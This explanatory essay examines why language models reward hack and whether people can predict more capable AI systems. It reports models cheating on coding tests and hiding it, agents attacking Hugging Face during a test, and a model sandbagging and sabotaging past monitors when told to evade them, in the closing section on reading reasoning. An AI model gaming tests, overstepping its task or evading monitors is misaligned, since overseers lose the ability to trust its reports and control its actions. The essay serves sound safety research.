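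The calculation also suggests that models will cheat most when honest work is failing, and some evidence from models' internal activity supports this. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories that did not involve hacking to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. Moderately reducing it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less.

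If the pattern caused cheating in the same way everywhere, it should also distinguish models that cheat from those that fail honestly. It didn't in GPT-OSS-20B, so a task going badly was apparently not enough to make that model cheat. Reducing the pattern too far also made the agent read failed tests as passes. A model that can't tell it is failing may cheat less only because it sees no need to.

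### What survives of Schneier's claim

Schneier's explanation works well for evolved programs. One of his examples in *When AIs Start Hacking* is a simulated creature that, much like Sims's creatures, reached a distant finish line by growing tall and falling over it. Ofria's organisms also show that Schneier's Volkswagen scenario is possible.

His explanation works less well for today's language models, which can often recognise cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at concealment suggest that it sometimes recognised its own cheating. If it knew the unwritten rules, ignorance of them can't explain why it broke them.

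But his warning about incomplete goals still holds. He compares AI to a genie that grants every wish in a way you'll regret, because no wish can list all the exceptions. He also writes that people "most often implicitly understand context and usually act in good faith". Understanding context is different from acting in good faith, and language models have made much more progress on understanding context. Teaching machines more about context, which he has suggested as a remedy, would therefore help when a machine lacks knowledge of the unwritten rules, but not when it has that knowledge and doesn't act on it.

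Reward hacking by language models is also weaker evidence than Schneier suggests that machines think outside the human box. People have written a great deal about gaming tests and finding loopholes in contracts, so a model could have learned the idea from that writing. Many people would have thought of upgrading the airline passenger. The 20-metre lens is a better example of a solution that people miss because of their common sense.

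### Indifference or shallow knowledge?

Like the people who failed the candle problem, a model may not think of something it knows when it needs it. When asked, it might correctly say that designers dislike cheating, yet not connect this with what it is doing in the middle of a long programming task. In a simple test where researchers ask the model about the rule and then watch what it does, this *shallow knowledge* would look like indifference.

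Researchers could separate the two by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | If knowledge is shallow | If the model is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a kind of loophole it has not seen before | It often fails to see that designers would object | It sees that they would object |
| Remind it of the rule just before it acts, with no penalty | It cheats much less | It cheats about as much |
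| Change only its chance of being caught | It cheats about as much | It cheats more when it is unlikely to be caught |

The o3 replication came close to the second and third tests. Clearer rules barely changed o3's behaviour but a threat changed it a lot, which favours indifference to the rules over ignorance of them. But the rules came at the start of the task, so o3 might no longer have been taking them into account by the time it cheated. A better experiment would include a reminder in one group of runs that copying the model counts as cheating, and add a penalty to that reminder in another group. Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline loopholes when its instructions stated their purpose, so the answer may depend on the model and the situation.

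Researchers can also test whether a model represents the rule while it cheats, by looking for a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether designers would object. If the pattern is absent when the model cheats, and switching it on stops the cheating, the model's knowledge of the rule was shallow. If the pattern is already strong and strengthening it changes nothing, the model is indifferent to the rule. The pattern in *Breaking Bad* doesn't settle this, because it tracks whether the task is going badly, not whether an action is allowed.

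*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o trained to reward hack showed more activity in one internal feature than versions without that training. The hack-trained versions still scored 0% for misalignment on the paper's main test, though the researchers report that reward hacking caused some subtler misbehaviour. The training evidently did more than teach the model specific hacks, but the feature's activity doesn't show whether the model recognised each hack as a violation.

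Developers also have evidence from training that outsiders usually lack. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, The Decoder reports. If a model began to cheat soon after a checker had rewarded it for cheating, and could recognise violations just as well before and after, that would be strong evidence that it was indifferent to the rules rather than unaware of them. A later fall in detected cheating would be harder to interpret because, as METR points out, the model may have stopped cheating or become better at avoiding the monitor, and tests before release can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

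## Can people predict what a more capable system will do?

A developer may know that a model will look for loopholes and still not know which one it will use. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can usually predict who will win but not how.

The Elo rating system gives a figure for who will win. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

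where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players can each expect 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91 and one of 800 points gives 0.99, which could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games. Now suppose the weaker player has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. Over 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a trillion. The weaker player can be almost certain of the result and almost certain to be wrong about how the game will go.

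Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how people can know what a more capable system is trying to do without being able to predict its actions. The term comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who recalled trying to write about a mind far greater than a human one until an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could do it. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play that move yourself and be as good as Deep Blue. So when its programmers made it better at chess than they were, they could no longer always predict its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

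Uncertainty about a more capable system's moves is different from uncertainty about random ones. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and you assign a probability to each of its possible moves in every position. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect RandomBlue to play much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move you didn't expect, it has probably found something you missed, and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

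### A known goal and demonstrated skill

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without knowing any of the turns in advance. That prediction depends on knowing that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

One reader commented that this isn't strange, because if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. That is a fair point, and it means you can predict a result from a goal even when the system isn't intelligent. But a more capable system can reach its goal despite more kinds of obstacle. Your friend can drive round a closed road, while a thermostat can't do much about a broken window.

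We mostly rely on past results to predict how a chess champion will play, and those results may not apply in new conditions. With a thermostat, we can look inside to see why it works. People could not have predicted from KataGo's record against professionals that it would lose to an attacking program that amateurs could beat. In the gift attack, KataGo gave away stones, which an observer who trusted its skill might have mistaken for a brilliant sacrifice. A surprising move is evidence of insight only if the system has shown skill in similar positions.

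People can also mispredict what a system will do because they are wrong about its goal. Someone who thought Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to apply the airline's policy would have predicted that it would refuse to change the passenger's flight. They would have predicted a workaround, though perhaps not which one, if they had thought it was trying to help the passenger within the wording of the policy. When people assume the wrong goal, their forecasts get worse as the system becomes more capable, because it gets better at achieving something else.

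### Three sources of surprise

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* lists greater skill as only one reason a system may surprise people. A system that is less competent than people overall may also surprise them by searching a part of the search space that they find hard to handle. The article suggests that most stories about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which fell over instead of walking, are an example. People can't predict what such a system will do, and they have no particular reason to expect it to succeed.

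A third source of surprise is knowledge that people lack. Someone in the 11th century would have understood how to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces. But they would have had no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even if they had seen the exact design, because they didn't know how a gas changes temperature when its pressure changes. Arbital calls a system *strongly* uncontainable when it can win with a plan like this, which people couldn't have invented and wouldn't recognise as good if they saw it beforehand.

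Few of the machine discoveries so far seem to be of this third kind. Mathematicians could follow the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture once they had it, and grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit comes closer, since an engineer who saw its layout would have had little reason to expect it to work. For human oversight, this means that people can approve or reject a plan they would never have thought of, as long as they can tell whether it is good, but their approval means little if the plan depends on facts they don't know.

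### Closed and rich domains

In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The game is *closed*, meaning people know all the options and can work out the best ones. A domain is *rich* if it has too many possibilities for people to search and they can't confidently rule out surprises. Chess is in between, because its rules exclude most things a player might do, but nobody can search all the games that remain.

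A program playing a game on a real machine may have options that the game's rules don't include. A hypothetical example on Arbital is a noughts and crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, and a forecast based on the test's intended rules would have missed that too.

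### Does reasoning make AI unpredictable?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a December 2024 talk that AI would become much harder to predict. In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he says that earlier deep learning was predictable because it essentially copied human intuition, the kind of judgement a person makes in a tenth of a second, whereas reasoning can consider many options and end somewhere unexpected. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, quotes him as saying, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." He gave the example of the best chess programs, which are unpredictable even to the best human players.

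AlphaGo's move 37 supports him, because it came from a long search and not from imitating people. But reasoning can also make a system easier to predict. A weak language model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers may give a different answer each time. A model that works through the multiplication correctly gives the same answer every time, and anyone with a calculator can predict it. Newer models don't always give more varied answers to open questions either. In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas varied less than those of the much older GPT-4o. Reasoning makes a system harder to predict mainly when it leads to good answers that the person predicting couldn't have worked out.

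Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can predict a system smarter than any person. It has three steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system.
3. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He means that nobody can predict such a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its goal. He acknowledges that this doesn't rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance. It also doesn't rule out predicting many individual actions. For example, a beginner can often foresee that a chess program will recapture its opponent's queen, but not how the rest of the game will go.

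The second step also doesn't account for the tools a person might use. The program that attacked KataGo was a bad player in general, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's next moves. Yampolskiy could reply that the network made the predictions, but developers can run copies of their systems too. A copy helps only if it is run in the same situations as the original and behaves the same way in tests as in use.

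People can sometimes guarantee that a system will stay within limits without knowing what it will do inside them. If the software running a chess game rejects illegal moves, no program can make one, however strong. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. Guarantees like the one in chess are much harder to give when nobody can list all the harmful actions in advance.

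He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with the proof in mind. But current neural networks are very hard to analyse this way.

### What limits a smarter system's options?

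The laws of physics apply to every system, however intelligent. For instance, no agent should be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reactions, an example from Yampolskiy's review. Michael Nielsen argues in the same review that people can use physics to rule out some possibilities, even if their other predictions about advanced AI become much less reliable. People can be wrong about what is physically possible, as Lord Kelvin was about flying machines. But Kelvin was making a judgement about engineering, whereas chemists have thoroughly tested the rule about lead and gold.

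Different goals can also require the same intermediate steps. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. In the same way, money, information and access to computers are useful for many purposes, so a capable system may seek them whatever its final goal. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, means people can be more confident about some of a system's intermediate steps than about its goal.

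A company can infer from instrumental convergence that it should protect its passwords, but not which password an agent will try to steal or how. Predictions based on it are also less reliable for a system with a small, short task. A program that has to sort a list and then stop gains little from acquiring money.

Training data also make language models more predictable, since a model's ideas tend to resemble what people have written. Someone who wants to know how a model might cheat on a programming test could start by reading about how people cheat on such tests. This approach becomes less reliable as developers use more reinforcement learning, because a model can then discover tricks that nobody has written about.

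### Is there much room above human performance?

In some fields, even a perfect system might not do much better than skilled people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for such limits in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They compare AI to electricity and, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They also don't think AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it.

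An invented election shows why forecasting might have a low ceiling. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where a result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

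Suppose a candidate seems to have a 70% chance of winning. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 and one who says 60% will average 0.22. If the rest is luck, even a more intelligent forecaster can't expect to beat 0.21. But it is hard to know how much is luck. A system with better information might find that the candidate's chance is really 95%, which would mean that the limit of 0.21 came from the forecasters' ignorance.

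*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. It suggests the argument may become outdated, since chess programs were also once weaker than grandmasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. On the same question, one AI system estimated 7% and another 8.8%, while a human with an excellent forecasting record said 5–10%. The answer won't be known until 2040, so the forecasts agree but can't yet be checked for accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect this agreement if good human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

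The second system's developer claims that the system multiplied its starting money by 100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi. If that is true, the system found many opportunities that other traders missed. But trading profits can also come from reacting faster, so they don't directly measure how well a system foresees political events.

### Do models come to represent the world alike?

Machines might also be easier to predict if they all represented the world in much the same way, and perhaps in the way people do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are coming to represent data more alike. As vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of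 an ideal reality behind appearances.

To test this, researchers can give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they find the *k* pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and they do the same for the captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

*s* = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

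Here *n* is the number of pairs, and *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in the two models. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

Some other measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Representations with more dimensions can look similar by chance when there are too few examples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and larger models have more layers to compare. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and recorded how high the score could get by chance. For example, if the real score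 were 0.40 and shuffled pairs rarely exceeded 0.35, the corrected score would be (0.40 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.08.

This correction removed most of the evidence that the models' overall structure was converging. The models still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that the trees shared. Larger models generally shared more links, even after correction. The agreement weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. Models seem to be converging more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

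But much of this agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a collection of 1,024 pictures is so small that an item's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it. For one pair of models, the score with ten neighbours was 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two of the ten. When the search covered 15 million pairs of pictures and text, the score fell to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with the same make of car in any pose. Pairs of models of the same type kept agreeing in larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Better language models also tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off among recent ones.

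According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), how much two models have in common also depends on their training and on how similarity is measured. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't prove that models represent the same reality. For example, two networks that learned to recognise cows by green backgrounds might group photographs the same way while both being wrong about what a cow is.

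These findings help only modestly in predicting a model's behaviour. If a model and a person group things in similar ways, the person is more likely to understand the model's options. But two chess players can see the same pieces and threats and still choose different moves. Koepke and colleagues also cite evidence that models can behave alike even when their internal representations differ. Most of these tests compare machines with other machines, so they don't show that a model represents the world as people do.

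### What developers can forecast in practice

Developers can look for weak points in a task before they give it to a model. For each test, they can ask what the easiest passing output would be. A person could have foreseen GenProg's empty list by reading the sorting test, without knowing how GenProg searched. Developers can also expect more cheating on tasks where honest work usually fails.

People can often predict the kind of strategy a system will find, too. After several new attacks had beaten KataGo's defences, people could reasonably expect another round of training to find one more. Predicting the gift attack in particular would have been much harder.

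Running the system many times gives more specific information, but may miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses. The formula for finding an answer in *n* attempts also gives the chance of seeing this behaviour in 1,000 test runs:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The developers would therefore probably see nothing wrong, yet a million uses would produce about 100 harmful actions. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when tested.

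People can't reliably predict a more capable system's exact actions, or a plan that depends on facts they don't know. They also can't reliably predict the outcome if they are unsure of the system's goal or use it in conditions where nobody has tested its skill.

### Reading a plan instead of predicting it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another program can then read the plan and stop it if they recognise that it is bad, without having to predict it. This wouldn't help much if people couldn't understand why a plan was dangerous, and a model may leave out some of what influences its choice. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

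OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text. These results come mostly from tests in which Astra was instructed to avoid detection, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

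Astra also uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI says its own findings show that people need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its written reasoning.
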